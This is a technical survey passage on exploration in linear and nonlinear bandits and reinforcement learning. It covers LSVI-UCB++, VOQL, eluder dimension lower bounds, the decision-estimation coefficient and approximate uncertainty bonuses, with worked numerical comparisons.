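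Acting on an old estimate does little harm, because until the determinant has doubled, the elliptical factor from the last update is at most $\sqrt2$ times the current one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had already used this rule to save computation in linear bandits, and it also saves computation here. LSVI-UCB++ has a total running time of order $d^4H^3AK$, compared with $d^2HAK^2$ for LSVI-UCB, so it is faster once $K$ exceeds about $d^2H^2$.

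### A failed proof and two ways around it

Hu and colleagues had already announced the optimal rate in 2022 for the algorithm LSVI-UCB+. The original version added a larger bonus to obtain a second, "over-optimistic" estimate $\dot V$, instead of taking a minimum over past estimates. They claimed in the proof that $\dot V_i \ge \hat V_j$ for all episodes $i \le j$. The weights from episode $i$ would then have been large enough for every later episode.

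The proof used induction backwards from the last step, so at step $h$ it could assume that $\dot V_{i,h+1} \ge \hat V_{j,h+1}$. But the algorithm built $\dot V_{i,h}$ from the backup of the ordinary estimate $\hat V_{i,h+1}$, so the proof required this backup to be at least that of $\hat V_{j,h+1}$. The assumption does not imply this. For example, if every next state has $\dot V_i = 6$, $\hat V_i = 4$ and $\hat V_j = 5$, the assumption holds, but the backup of $\hat V_i$ is smaller than that of $\hat V_j$.

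He and colleagues found the error. Alekh Agarwal, Yujia Jin and Tong Zhang found it independently, and add in *VOQL* that changing the analysis alone could not repair the original algorithm. LSVI-UCB++ needs no over-optimistic estimate because its minimum and rare updates make $\hat V$ decrease directly.

VOQL keeps an over-optimistic estimate but computes it differently. Its regression takes its own next-step values as targets, not those of $\hat V$, and gives all observations equal weight. Write $U$ for this estimate as a function of state and action, $\hat Q$ for the ordinary optimistic one and $b$ for the bonus in $\hat Q$. The estimate $U$ includes $2b$ and a larger bonus that covers its own regression error. For $i \le j$, and leaving out the caps,

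$$U_{i,h} \;\ge\; \mathcal{B}_h U_{i,h+1} + 2b_{i,h} \;\ge\; \mathcal{B}_h\hat V_{j,h+1} + 2b_{j,h} \;\ge\; \hat Q_{j,h},$$

where $\mathcal{B}_hU_{i,h+1}$ is the backup of $\max_a U_{i,h+1}(\cdot,a)$. The middle inequality uses the induction assumption in the form that the proof supplies, together with bonuses that shrink as data accumulate. The last one holds because the fit in $\hat Q_{j,h}$ exceeds its backup by at most $b_{j,h}$.

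The learner normally acts on $\hat Q$. If the value of $\hat Q$ falls below that of $U$ by more than a threshold during an episode, the learner acts on $U$ for the rest of that episode. The threshold shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$, and the expected number of episodes in which the learner switches to $U$ is at most of order $K/H^3$.

The corrected version of LSVI-UCB+ adopts the minimum and the rare updates, and its erratum credits the other two papers with reaching the optimal rate first. With rewards of up to 1 per step, and without constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

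| Algorithm | Regret | Fixed term for $d = H = 10$ | Episodes before the bound is below LSVI-UCB's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB++ | $d\sqrt{H^3K} + d^7H^8$ | $10^{15}$ | about $10^{23}$ |
| LSVI-UCB+, corrected | $d\sqrt{H^3K} + d^9H^6$ | $10^{15}$ | about $10^{23}$ |
| VOQL | $d\sqrt{H^3K} + d^6H^6$ | $10^{12}$ | about $10^{17}$ |

The gap therefore closes only after more episodes than any learner will ever play. Agarwal, Jin and Zhang did not try to make the fixed term small, and they expect that a more careful analysis could reduce it.

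### Nonlinear classes

VOQL also works for a general class $\mathcal{F}$ of $N$ functions. It assumes the same completeness as F-LSVI, and also that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the expected value of $(r + V(s'))^2$ for every function $V$ of the next state $s'$, where $r$ is the reward. The second assumption is needed because the learner fits squared values to estimate variances.

Weighted data require a weighted measure of extrapolation. For a small $\alpha > 0$, the generalised eluder dimension of $\mathcal{F}$ is the largest value of

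$$\sum_{i}\min\left\{1,\; \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\sup_{f,f'\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{(f(x_i)-f'(x_i))^2}{\lambda+\sum_{j<i}(f(x_j)-f'(x_j))^2/\sigma_j^2} \right\}$$

over all sequences of $K$ points $x_i$ and weights $\sigma_i \ge \alpha$. It is a weighted form of the squared eluder coefficient. For linear functions it is of order $d$ up to logarithms. In general it is not comparable with the ordinary eluder dimension, because the weights can be chosen to make the sum large.

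Writing $D$ for this dimension, VOQL's regret for rewards of up to 1 per step is of order

$$\sqrt{D\,\log N\; H^3K}$$

up to logarithms, plus a term that does not grow with $\sqrt K$. If the various dimensions are of similar size, this is smaller than GOLF's bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$, and VOQL needs only regressions and a subsampled bonus where GOLF needs a joint search. It is smaller than the bound for online subsampling by a factor of $\sqrt{H\cdot D\cdot\log N(\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A})}$. When $H = 10$ and the other two quantities are 100, that factor is about 316. The saving comes from the same split as in linear MDPs, which confines the number of state-action pairs to the smaller term.

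### Bandits with unknown noise levels

In a bandit whose rewards, noise and functions are at most $B$ in absolute value, the plain optimistic least-squares rule has a regret bound of order $B\sqrt{\dim_E T\log|\mathcal{F}|}$, no matter how small the variance is. Pacchiano sorts the observations by the width of the confidence set, which makes the main term of the bound depend on the variance instead of $B$.

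Comparing a function $f$ with the truth $f^\star$ involves the noise term $\sum_i \eta_i\,(f(x_i)-f^\star(x_i))$. On observations where the remaining functions differ by at most $\tau$, each term of this sum is at most $B\tau$. A separate regression on those observations can therefore have a squared radius of order $(\sigma^2 + B\tau)\log|\mathcal{F}|$, instead of the usual $B^2\log|\mathcal{F}|$. As $\tau$ shrinks, the $\sigma^2$ term dominates. The levels of Chu and colleagues similarly separate observations by the size of their bonus.

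If the variance is the same in every round, even though the learner doesn't know it, the regret is of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\dim_E\,T\log|\mathcal{F}|} + B\dim_E\log|\mathcal{F}| .$$

Ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors, this is about 900 for $B = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$, an eluder dimension of 10, 1,000 functions and a million rounds, compared with 8,300 for the plain rule. Earlier results for general classes required the learner to observe the variances or to know the family of noise distributions.

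If the variances change from round to round, the main term becomes $\dim_E\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{F}|\sum_t\sigma_t^2}$. Pacchiano suspects that the extra factor of $\sqrt{\dim_E}$ comes from the analysis, not the algorithm. He also cites a lower bound of order $\sqrt{\dim_E\sum_t\sigma_t^2} + \dim_E$ for some classes with many actions, when the variances are hidden and may depend on the action. For linear rewards, the SAVE algorithm achieves $d\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}$ up to logarithms.

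### When the best action wins by a margin

Regret of order $\sqrt K$ arises in problems where a wrong action is almost as good as the best one. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest positive value of $V_h^\star(s) - Q_h^\star(s,a)$ over all steps, states and actions. If $\Delta > 0$, the regret can grow as slowly as a power of $\log K$. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* proved an expected regret of order $d^3H^5/\Delta$ for LSVI-UCB, up to logarithms. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove order

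$$\frac{d^2H^3}{\Delta} + d^6H^5$$

for a slightly modified LSVI-UCB++, again up to logarithms.

Their proof considers only the $L$ episodes in which the learner takes at least one suboptimal action, and only the part of each episode from the first such action onwards. At that action, the optimistic estimate exceeds the true value of the learner's policy by at least $\Delta$. If $X$ is the sum of these excesses, then $\Delta L \le X$. The expected regret is at most the expected value of $X$, and the variance-weighted analysis, restricted to these $L$ episodes, bounds $X$ by order $d\sqrt{H^3L} + d^6H^5$. Substituting $L \le X/\Delta$ gives

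$$X \;\lesssim\; d\sqrt{\frac{H^3X}{\Delta}} + d^6H^5,$$

and solving for $X$ gives the stated rate.

The fixed term is large here too. For $d = H = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, it is $10^{11}$, while the gap-dependent term is $10^6$ and the entire older bound for LSVI-UCB is $10^9$. The new bound is smaller only when $\Delta$ is below about $1/d^3$, which is 0.001 here. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the regret of LSVI-UCB++ grew roughly logarithmically and was lower than that of the other algorithms tested.

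Zhang and colleagues also prove that, on some linear MDP, every algorithm that keeps adding an elliptical bonus to a ridge regression has regret of at least order $d^2H^3/\Delta$, given enough episodes. The result applies to LSVI-UCB and LSVI-UCB++. Their lower bound for arbitrary algorithms is $dH^3\log K/\Delta$.

A linear bandit shows how the bonus can increase regret by a factor of $d$. With a multiplier of order $\sqrt d$, the bonus in a direction stays above $\Delta$ until the learner has about $d/\Delta^2$ observations there, although about $1/\Delta^2$ would be enough to tell two fixed actions apart. If each observation adds $\Delta$ to the regret, exploring $d$ directions adds $d^2/\Delta$ instead of $d/\Delta$. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether another exploration method can avoid this extra factor in linear MDPs.

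## Where the width argument fails or gives weak bounds

The width argument assumes that the function class contains the functions the learner needs, and it gives a useful bound only if the eluder dimension is moderate. Either condition can fail. Even when both hold, optimism can be an inefficient way to explore.

### Models that are slightly wrong

Jin and colleagues extend the guarantee for LSVI-UCB to problems that are only approximately linear. They assume that some linear MDP matches the true rewards and transition probabilities to within $\zeta$, with the error in the transitions measured by total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). The backup of a value estimate can then differ from a linear function by an amount of order $\zeta H$.

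Unlike noise, these errors can all have the same sign. If $e_i$ is the error in the $i$-th regression target, it enters the fit at $\phi$ with weight $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_i$. The squares of these weights add up to at most $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, up to a constant,

$$\Big|\sum_{i<k} \phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_i\, e_i\Big| \;\le\; \zeta H\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}.$$

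The bonus multiplier therefore has to grow with $\sqrt k$. With $\iota = \log(2dT/\delta)$, Jin and colleagues use

$$\sqrt{\beta_k} = c\,H\big( d\sqrt{\iota} + \zeta\sqrt{dk} \big)$$

in episode $k$, which allows for an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in the second term. The regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d^3H^3T\iota^2} + \zeta dHT\sqrt\iota .$$

The second term adds $\zeta dH^2$ per episode, up to logarithms, no matter how much data the learner collects. For $d = H = 10$ and $\zeta = 0.001$, this is 1, a tenth of the largest possible total reward in an episode. The second term exceeds the first after about ten million episodes. The learner also needs to know an upper bound on $\zeta$ to set the bonus.

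A learner that relies on a wrong model can't avoid some loss proportional to $T$. Suppose a bandit has two actions with a single feature, equal to 1 for the first action and 0.98 for the second, and true mean rewards of 0.50 and 0.51. The linear function $0.51x$ is correct to within about 0.01 at both. But any increasing linear function ranks the first action higher, so LinUCB always takes it and loses 0.01 per round. A larger bonus multiplier doesn't help because the bonus is also proportional to the feature.

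### Regression without completeness

Without completeness, the backup of a value estimate may lie outside the function class, possibly far from it. Least squares then converges to the best approximation in the class on the data. The remaining error does not shrink, but the bonus does, so after enough episodes the bonus no longer covers the error. The regression at the previous step then builds its targets from these inaccurate estimates.

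GOLF, which searches a confidence set and adds no bonus, fails in a different way. If the class contains the optimal value function, the learner remains optimistic, but wrong candidates can also stay in the confidence set. Suppose a candidate assigns value 0.3 to a next state, and an action with no reward always leads there. The backup for that action is 0.3, but every function available at the earlier step gives the action either 0.6 or 1. If the candidate assigns 0.6 to the action, it has the smallest possible loss and never leaves the confidence set, despite a Bellman error of 0.3.

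The difficulty extends beyond these two algorithms. Foster and Rakhlin show that having the optimal value function in the class is not enough for reinforcement learning from a reasonable amount of data. Even OLIVE, which doesn't need completeness, requires the average Bellman errors to have low-dimensional structure.

### One ReLU unit

The bound on the eluder dimension of generalised linear models depends on the ratio of the link function's largest slope to its smallest. It is infinite for the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max\{z, 0\}$, a standard building block of neural networks, because the slope is zero for negative $z$. Li and colleagues prove that this is a real obstacle. They consider functions of the form

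$$f(x) = \max\{\theta^\top x + b,\; 0\}$$

for $d$-dimensional points $x$ of length at most 1, with $\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + b^2 \le 4$. Choose a set of unit vectors in which every two have an inner product of at most $1-\varepsilon$. For each vector $u$ in the set, define

$$f_u(x) = \max\{u^\top x - (1-\varepsilon),\; 0\}.$$

This function equals $\varepsilon$ at $u$ and 0 at every other vector in the set. So if the true function is zero everywhere, a learner that tries all the other vectors learns nothing about the value at $u$. Scaling the functions up slightly makes the difference from zero at $u$ exceed $\varepsilon$, as the definition requires. The eluder dimension is therefore at least the size of the set.

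The set can contain at least $(1/(2\varepsilon))^{(d-1)/2}$ vectors. (Li and colleagues give the exponent as $d/2$, but their packing bound is for the whole ball, and the vectors lie on its surface, which has one dimension fewer.) For $d = 21$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, although the class has only 22 parameters. The class's log covering number is of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as for linear functions, so the difficulty is extrapolation, not overfitting.

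Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently prove an exponential lower bound on the eluder dimension and show that no algorithm can avoid the difficulty. Their example uses the reward $\max\{\theta^\top a - 0.9,\, 0\}$ for unit vectors $\theta$ and $a$. For $d = 21$, fewer than one direction in 30 million gives any reward. If $\theta$ is random, every learner needs at least 16 million trials for a 50% chance of finding such a direction, even without noise.

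A leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope $\alpha$ for negative $z$, is not a way out for larger networks. If $g$ is the leaky version, then

$$g(z) + \alpha\, g(-z) = (1-\alpha^2)\max\{z,0\},$$

so two leaky units reproduce an ordinary one.

Optimism can also fail when the true reward is simple. Dong and colleagues consider a linear reward on the unit sphere and a class of two-layer networks of width $d$. The class contains functions that add a narrow peak to a linear function, so the optimistic learner spends exponentially many rounds checking for peaks that don't exist.

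Dong and colleagues respond by aiming for a local maximum, an action that no small change can noticeably improve. Their algorithm, ViOlin, fits a model that predicts the reward, its gradient and its curvature, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward, without adding a bonus. For two-layer networks and accuracy $\epsilon$, its regret relative to an approximate local maximum is of order $T^{3/4}/\epsilon^2$. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension of the action, but it requires noiseless rewards.

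### Logistic models with large parameters

A logistic curve has a positive slope everywhere, but the slope becomes tiny at extreme scores. Bakhtiari and colleagues study how this affects the eluder dimension. They measure the error of a predicted probability $q$, when the true one is $p$, by the expected excess log loss,

$$D(p,q) = p\log\frac pq + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} .$$

In their version of the dimension, a new point is independent of earlier ones at scale $\omega$ if some function has total excess loss at most $\omega$ on the earlier points and more than $\omega$ at the new one.

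The proof of the lower bound uses nearly orthogonal unit vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, all orthogonal to another unit vector $e$. The actions are $a_j = (e + x_j)/\sqrt2$, the true parameter is $\theta^\star = -(S/\sqrt2)\,e$, and the alternatives are $\theta_j = \theta^\star + (S/\sqrt2)\,x_j$. Under the true parameter, every action has a score of $-S/2$ and a probability of about $e^{-S/2}$. Under $\theta_j$, action $a_j$ has a score of 0 and a probability of 1/2, while the others still have scores close to $-S/2$. The class therefore behaves much like the indicators, with one good action among many bad ones. $N$ can grow exponentially with the dimension.

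Let $b$ be the smaller of $\lfloor S\rfloor$ and $d-1$, and let $L$ be the logarithm of the slope at 0 divided by twice the slope at $-S/2$, or 0 if this is negative. For $S \ge 4$ and scales up to 1/8, the dimension is at least

$$\frac{d-1}{4b}\exp\left( \min\left\{ \frac{b}{16},\; \frac{L^2}{8S+4L} \right\} \right).$$

With enough features, the exponent is close to $S/40$ for large $S$. Because of the factor in front of the exponential, the bound exceeds $d-1$ only when $S$ is at least about 290, where the true probabilities in the construction are about $e^{-145}$. Bakhtiari and colleagues also state a simpler corollary with the exponent $b/4300$, which exceeds $d-1$ only when $S$ is at least about 53,000. For $S = 10$ and $d > 10$, even the sharper formula gives only about $0.03(d-1)$. The exponential growth is therefore proved only for parameters far larger than any application would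 use.

### Limiting the scale of the errors

Bakhtiari and colleagues want regret bounds that improve when the best action has a small cost. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the best mean cost is $c^\star$, a small-cost bound has a leading term of the form $\sqrt{c^\star\,\Gamma\,T}$, where $\Gamma$ measures the difficulty of the class. In a logistic model, $c^\star$ can be as small as $e^{-S}$, but a dimension in $\Gamma$ that grows exponentially with $S$ can cancel the benefit.

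Their algorithm, ℓ-UCB, keeps every function whose total loss on past data is within $\beta$ of the smallest, and plays the action with the lowest predicted cost under any of them. The loss must satisfy

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{p+q} \le \gamma\, D(p,q)$$

for some constant $\gamma$. Log loss does, but squared error does not. For costs of 0.01 and 0.03, the squared difference is 0.0004, while the left-hand side above is 0.01, so this measure is much more sensitive to differences between small costs.

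The standard eluder dimension takes the longest sequence over all scales above $\varepsilon$, whereas the localised dimension considers only scales between $\varepsilon$ and an upper limit $\sigma$. For a logistic model with $\sigma = 1/(12e^S)$, the localised dimension is of order $d\log(1 + S^2/\varepsilon)$, with no exponential factor. At these scales, the relevant functions have scores within 1 of the true ones, and over that range the slope of the logistic curve changes by at most a factor of $e$. The proof can therefore treat the model as linear, with each feature vector weighted by the square root of the slope, and apply the elliptical potential argument.

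The regret analysis splits the rounds in two. If the selected function has an excess loss of at most $\sigma$ at the action played, the localised dimension bounds the total cost. The number of other rounds is at most

$$\Big(\frac{4\beta}{\sigma}+1\Big)\dim(\sigma) + 1,$$

where $\dim(\sigma)$ is the dimension at the single scale $\sigma$, and each of these rounds costs at most 1. For the logistic model, the regret is at most of order

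$$\sqrt{c^\star\, d\,\beta\,T} + d\,\beta\, e^S S\log(1+S),$$

up to logarithms of $ST$, with $\beta$ of order $Sd\log(ST)$. The result requires only a logistic formula for the mean cost. The costs themselves can follow any distribution between 0 and 1.

The exponential factor now appears only in the second term, which hardly grows with $T$ but is very large. For $S = d = 10$, a million rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, the paper's formula gives a $\beta$ of about 349,000. The second term is then about $1.8\times10^{12}$, even if its unspecified constant is 1.

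ℓ-GOLF applies the same change to reinforcement learning, replacing the squared error in GOLF with a general loss. It requires the total cost of an episode to be at most 1. If $v^\star$ is the lowest achievable expected cost of an episode, the leading term of its regret is of order $\sqrt{HKv^\star\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ contains the sum of the localised dimensions over the $H$ steps. Earlier algorithms for logistic bandits began with a warm-up phase that sampled actions so as to narrow the confidence set. A reinforcement learner can't always do that because it can't jump to whichever state it needs data from. Localisation is part of the analysis alone, so ℓ-GOLF needs no warm-up.

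### Weighting errors by the slope

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) instead builds the shape of the logistic curve into the dimension. The learner picks two actions in each round and sees only which one wins. The probability that $x$ beats $x'$ is a logistic function of $f^\star(x) - f^\star(x')$, where $f^\star$ gives the true mean rewards.

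In their locally sensitive eluder dimension, earlier pairs still count by their excess log loss, but the error at a new pair is the slope of the logistic curve at the true score times the squared error in the score. This change matters when the curve is flat at the true score and a wrong function predicts a score on the steep part. If the true score is $-10$ and the prediction is 0, the excess log loss is 0.69, but the new error measure is only 0.0045. The sequence that Bakhtiari and colleagues use for their lower bound therefore no longer counts as independent at moderate scales. For linear rewards the dimension is of order $d\log(1+1/\varepsilon)$ for fixed $S$, without an upper limit on the scale.

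Their algorithm, GINOP, chooses the pair that maximises

$$\hat f(x) + \hat f(x') + w(x,x'),$$

where $w(x,x')$ is the width of the confidence set for the difference between the two rewards. Comparing an action with itself has zero width, so the bonus favours pairs that provide information. For linear rewards the regret is of order $d\sqrt T + \kappa d^3$ up to logarithms, where $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope. The main term doesn't contain $\kappa$ because the ideal choice is to play the best action twice. The score is then 0, where the logistic curve is steepest. For rewards between $-5$ and 5, however, $\kappa$ is about 22,000, so the second term is about $2\times10^7$ when $d = 10$.

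Ben Yahmed and colleagues also call the localised approach vacuous, but their objection concerns an earlier definition, which restricted the class to functions close to the truth. The proof then had to count the rounds in which the selected function lay outside this subset. That count could grow in proportion to $T$, because a function can be accurate at every action the learner plays and inaccurate elsewhere. Bakhtiari and colleagues have since corrected their paper, and the new definition limits only the errors at the actions played. The bound given above limits the number of rounds with larger errors.

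### Actions that an optimistic learner never tries

An optimistic learner takes an action only if it might be the best. In the earlier example, only one of 1,000 actions gives a reward. If we add a guide action whose reward is $i/2000$ when action $i$ is the good one, a learner can identify the good action by taking the guide once, losing less than 1. But the guide's reward can never exceed 0.5, and every untried ordinary action has an upper bound of 1, so the optimistic learner never takes the guide and still loses 499.5 on average.

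The same can happen without a special guide action. Dong and colleagues describe a linear bandit in which the true parameter has a single non-zero entry. Suppose that entry is 1, there are 1,024 possible positions and the actions are unit vectors. An action spread evenly over half the positions gives a positive reward only if the entry is among them, so ten such actions are enough to find it. An optimistic learner instead tests one position at a time. This advantage disappears when rewards are noisy. If the noise has variance 1, distinguishing a reward of $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$ from 0 takes at least hundreds of trials of the first action alone. Dong and colleagues prove that with such noise every algorithm needs on the order of $d$ samples for this class.

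Noise does not always rescue optimism, however. Take a linear bandit with true parameter $(1,0)$, noise of variance 1 and three actions:

| Action | Mean reward | Information about the second entry, per trial |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(0.99, 0.02)$ | 0.99 | 0.0004 |

The third action would be better than the first only if the second entry of the parameter were above 0.5. About $8\log T$ trials of the second action rule this out, with a regret of $8\log T$. An optimistic learner stops choosing the second action after about $2\log T$ trials, when its upper bound drops below 1. The learner must then get the remaining information from the third action, which takes about $15{,}000\log T$ trials with a regret of 0.01 each. For large $T$, its total regret is about $152\log T$, which is 19 times the regret of testing the second action $8\log T$ times.

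Optimism can fail outright when there are contexts. Suppose each of 1,000 contexts appears once, and a safe action always gives a reward of 0.9. Under one function in the class, a second action always gives 0. For each context, the class also contains a function under which the second action gives 1 in that context and 0 in all others. If the first function is true, the optimistic learner tries the second action in every context, because observations from earlier contexts cannot rule out a reward of 1 in the current one. It loses 900 in total compared with always taking the safe action, which would lose nothing in this case and at most 0.1 in total under any other function in the class.

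### The decision-estimation coefficient

Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin introduced a measure in 2021 that weighs the cost of an action directly against the information it provides. For a bandit with current estimate $\hat f$ and a number $\gamma > 0$, the decision-estimation coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\hat f) = \min_p\, \max_{f\in\mathcal F}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\Big[ \max_{a'} f(a') - f(a) - \gamma\big(f(a)-\hat f(a)\big)^2 \Big].$$

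The learner chooses a probability distribution $p$ over actions before an imagined opponent chooses the true function. The first two terms in the brackets are the regret. The last term offsets this regret for actions where the estimate is wrong, because trying them can improve the learner's next estimate.

In each round $t$, the learner computes an estimate $\hat f_t$ and draws its action from the minimising distribution. Since $f^\star$ is one of the functions the opponent can choose, the expected regret is at most

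$$\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\hat f_t) + \gamma\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T \big(f^\star(a_t)-\hat f_t(a_t)\big)^2 .$$

For a finite class and bounded rewards, a suitable online estimator keeps the second sum to order $\log|\mathcal F|$.

For example, suppose there are a million ordinary actions and 20 guide actions. Each guide gives a reward of 0 or 0.5 according to one binary digit of the good action's number. With no data, let the estimate be the average of all the functions, which is about 0.25 at every guide. Whichever function is true, the squared error at a guide is about $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. The coefficient subtracts $\gamma$ times this error from the regret. Playing a random guide has a regret of at most 1, so the coefficient is at most 0 once $\gamma$ is slightly above 16. Other averages of the functions can require a larger $\gamma$, but $\gamma = 6{,}400$ is always enough. Without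 the guides, the coefficient for the uniform average stays above 0.9 until $\gamma$ reaches about 100,000. Once the estimate gives most of its weight to one function, the learner can play that function's best action.

The guides remain useful with noise. If the noise is normal with variance 1, 127 trials of each guide are enough to identify all 20 digits with probability at least 95%. That is 2,540 trials in total, whereas an optimistic learner tries half a million ordinary actions on average before it first tries the good one.

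For contextual bandits with $A$ actions, a simple formula solves the problem well enough. The SquareCB algorithm gives action $a$ the probability

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{\lambda + 2\gamma\big(\max_{a'}\hat f(a') - \hat f(a)\big)},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For estimates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and $\gamma = 100$, the probabilities are about 94%, 4.7% and 1.2%. The coefficient is then of order $A/\gamma$, so the best choice of $\gamma$ gives a regret of order $\sqrt{AT\log|\mathcal F|}$ with no eluder dimension. In the example with 1,000 contexts, this is about 118 up to constants, compared with the optimistic learner's 900. According to Foster and Rakhlin, Uber and Expedia are among the companies that have used SquareCB or its sampling rule.

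In general the method is much harder to use. In every round, the learner has to solve the min-max problem over all distributions on actions and all functions in the class. It also needs an estimator with a guarantee that holds on data the learner selects. The standard choice for a finite class keeps a separate weight for every function, which is impossible for a class with $10^{20}$ members. In reinforcement learning, the general version estimates a full model of rewards and transitions, so the estimation error depends on the size of the model class. A learner that estimates only values avoids this dependence.

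Foster and Rakhlin show that a version of the coefficient also gives a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm, and that the upper and lower bounds match up to estimation error. When the coefficient is large, as it must be for the ReLU bandit, no other exploration rule can achieve low regret.

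## Approximate bonuses and randomised alternatives in practice

A learner that represents values with a neural network can't use the elliptical formula directly, because the network's output isn't linear in its weights. To find how far the true value at a point $x$ could lie above its estimate, it would have to solve

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\; f(x)-\hat f(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \big(f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2\le\beta .$$

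A matching minimisation gives the bottom of the confidence set at $x$, and the width is the distance between top and bottom.

For linear functions, when the constraint includes the ridge penalty, the maximum is the elliptical bonus $\sqrt\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, which can be computed with one multiplication by a stored matrix.

For a neural network, the set of weights that satisfy the constraint has no such simple shape. Gradient ascent can find a function that fits the old data and predicts a high value at $x$, but another may predict a higher one, so the resulting bonus can be too small. The learner would also have to repeat the search for every action it compares. Sampling past points by their sensitivity shortens the sum in the constraint but still requires the search over $\mathcal F$. Even computing the bonus exactly might not help, since the eluder dimension of a single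 ReLU unit is exponential in the input dimension.

One shortcut replaces the constraint with a penalty and maximises $f(x)-\mu\sum_i(f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i))^2$ for a fixed $\mu$. In the linear case, where $u=\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ is the squared elliptical factor, the penalised solution adds a bonus of $u/(2\mu)$ to the prediction, while the constrained one adds $\sqrt{\beta u}$. The two are equal only if $\mu=\sqrt{u/\beta}/2$, which varies with $x$.

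### Last-layer features, ensembles and random networks

The most direct approximation treats the activations of the network's last hidden layer as the features $\phi$ and computes the elliptical bonus from them. The proofs for linear models don't carry over, because they assume that the features are known in advance and that the true values are linear in them. Here the features are learned from the same data, and the true values may not be linear in them. The features also change during training, so a Gram matrix built from old features no longer describes the current network. If training has made the features insensitive to some property of the state, a state that is new only in that property gets a small bonus.

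An ensemble estimates the uncertainty from the disagreement between several fitted models. In the linear case, it can reproduce the elliptical factor exactly. Suppose each member fits its own noisy copy of the targets, with independent Gaussian noise $\xi_i$ of variance 1, and the penalty pulls it towards its own random vector $w_0$ with covariance $\lambda^{-1}I$. Its solution is

$$\hat w+\Lambda^{-1}\Big(\sum_i\phi_i\xi_i+\lambda w_0\Big).$$

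The term in brackets has covariance $\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top+\lambda I=\Lambda$, so the solution has covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$ and its prediction at $\phi$ has variance exactly $u$. With ten ensemble members, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter. In the randomised value functions method of Osband and colleagues, the learner uses the same kind of perturbation but computes no bonus. It fits one perturbed value function before each episode and acts greedily on it throughout. Neural networks have no such variance formula, and ensemble members may agree even where data are missing.

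Random-network bonuses use a fixed network with random weights, which maps each state to an arbitrary output. A second network learns to predict that output on the states the learner visits, and its prediction error serves as the bonus. In a linear version with a random target vector of covariance $I$, the root-mean-square error after ridge regression is $\lambda\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-2}\phi}$. If each action has its own feature and $\lambda=1$, this error is $1/(n+1)$ for an action tried $n$ times, so it shrinks faster than the elliptical factor, $1/\sqrt{n+1}$.

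Bai, Wang and colleagues describe a further weakness of novelty bonuses in *Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration* (2021). If every observation contains fresh irrelevant noise, such as moving clouds in a camera image, every state looks new. They write that bonuses based on counts or prediction errors, including those from random networks, remain vulnerable to this in practice. Their method learns a compressed representation that keeps only what helps predict the next state. The ideal bonus is the square root of the information that a transition would provide about the model's parameters.

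For a linear model with one output and unit Gaussian noise, that information is $\frac12\log(1+u)$, so its square root is close to $\sqrt{u/2}$ when $u$ is small. Bai and colleagues prove a connection of this kind to the bonus in LSVI-UCB for linear MDPs. They ran a learned approximation on Atari games with added noise, where it outperformed several earlier exploration methods, but it has no regret bound.

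With separate features and $\lambda=1$, the different quantities compare as follows, before any multiplier:

| Quantity | 4 trials | 100 trials | Falls as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptical factor, $\sqrt u$ | 0.45 | 0.10 | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Spread of the randomised ensemble | 0.45 | 0.10 | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Square root of the information | 0.30 | 0.07 | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Random-network error | 0.20 | 0.01 | $1/n$ |
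| Squared elliptical factor, $u$ | 0.20 | 0.01 | $1/n$ |

The error of an average over $n$ trials falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so a bonus that falls as $1/n$ will eventually be too small to cover this error, whatever its multiplier. With unit noise and a multiplier of 10, the bonus drops below one standard error after about 98 trials. From then on, an unlucky run can make the learner abandon the best action.

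### A simulation with four exploration rules

Even when the exact bonus is easy to compute, its theoretical multiplier can be a poor choice. Russo and Van Roy simulated a linear bandit with ten features, 100 actions and 1,000 rounds. They drew the true parameter from a Gaussian with covariance $10I$, used Gaussian noise with variance 1, and averaged the results over 5,000 trials.

| Exploration rule | What they tuned or supplied | Average regret |
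|---|---|---|
| Optimism with the 2011 self-normalised bound | penalty, confidence level, true length of $w^\star$ | 339.7 |
| Optimism with a bound from work on Gaussian processes | confidence level | 198.7 |
| Posterior sampling | the prior and the noise distribution | 97.5 |
| Optimism with a tuned multiplier | the multiplier, for exactly 1,000 rounds | 68.9 |

Both theoretical bounds performed badly. Russo and Van Roy set the allowed failure probability $\delta$ to 1 for both because this gave the lowest regret. The theorems guarantee nothing at that setting, yet the bonuses were still too large.

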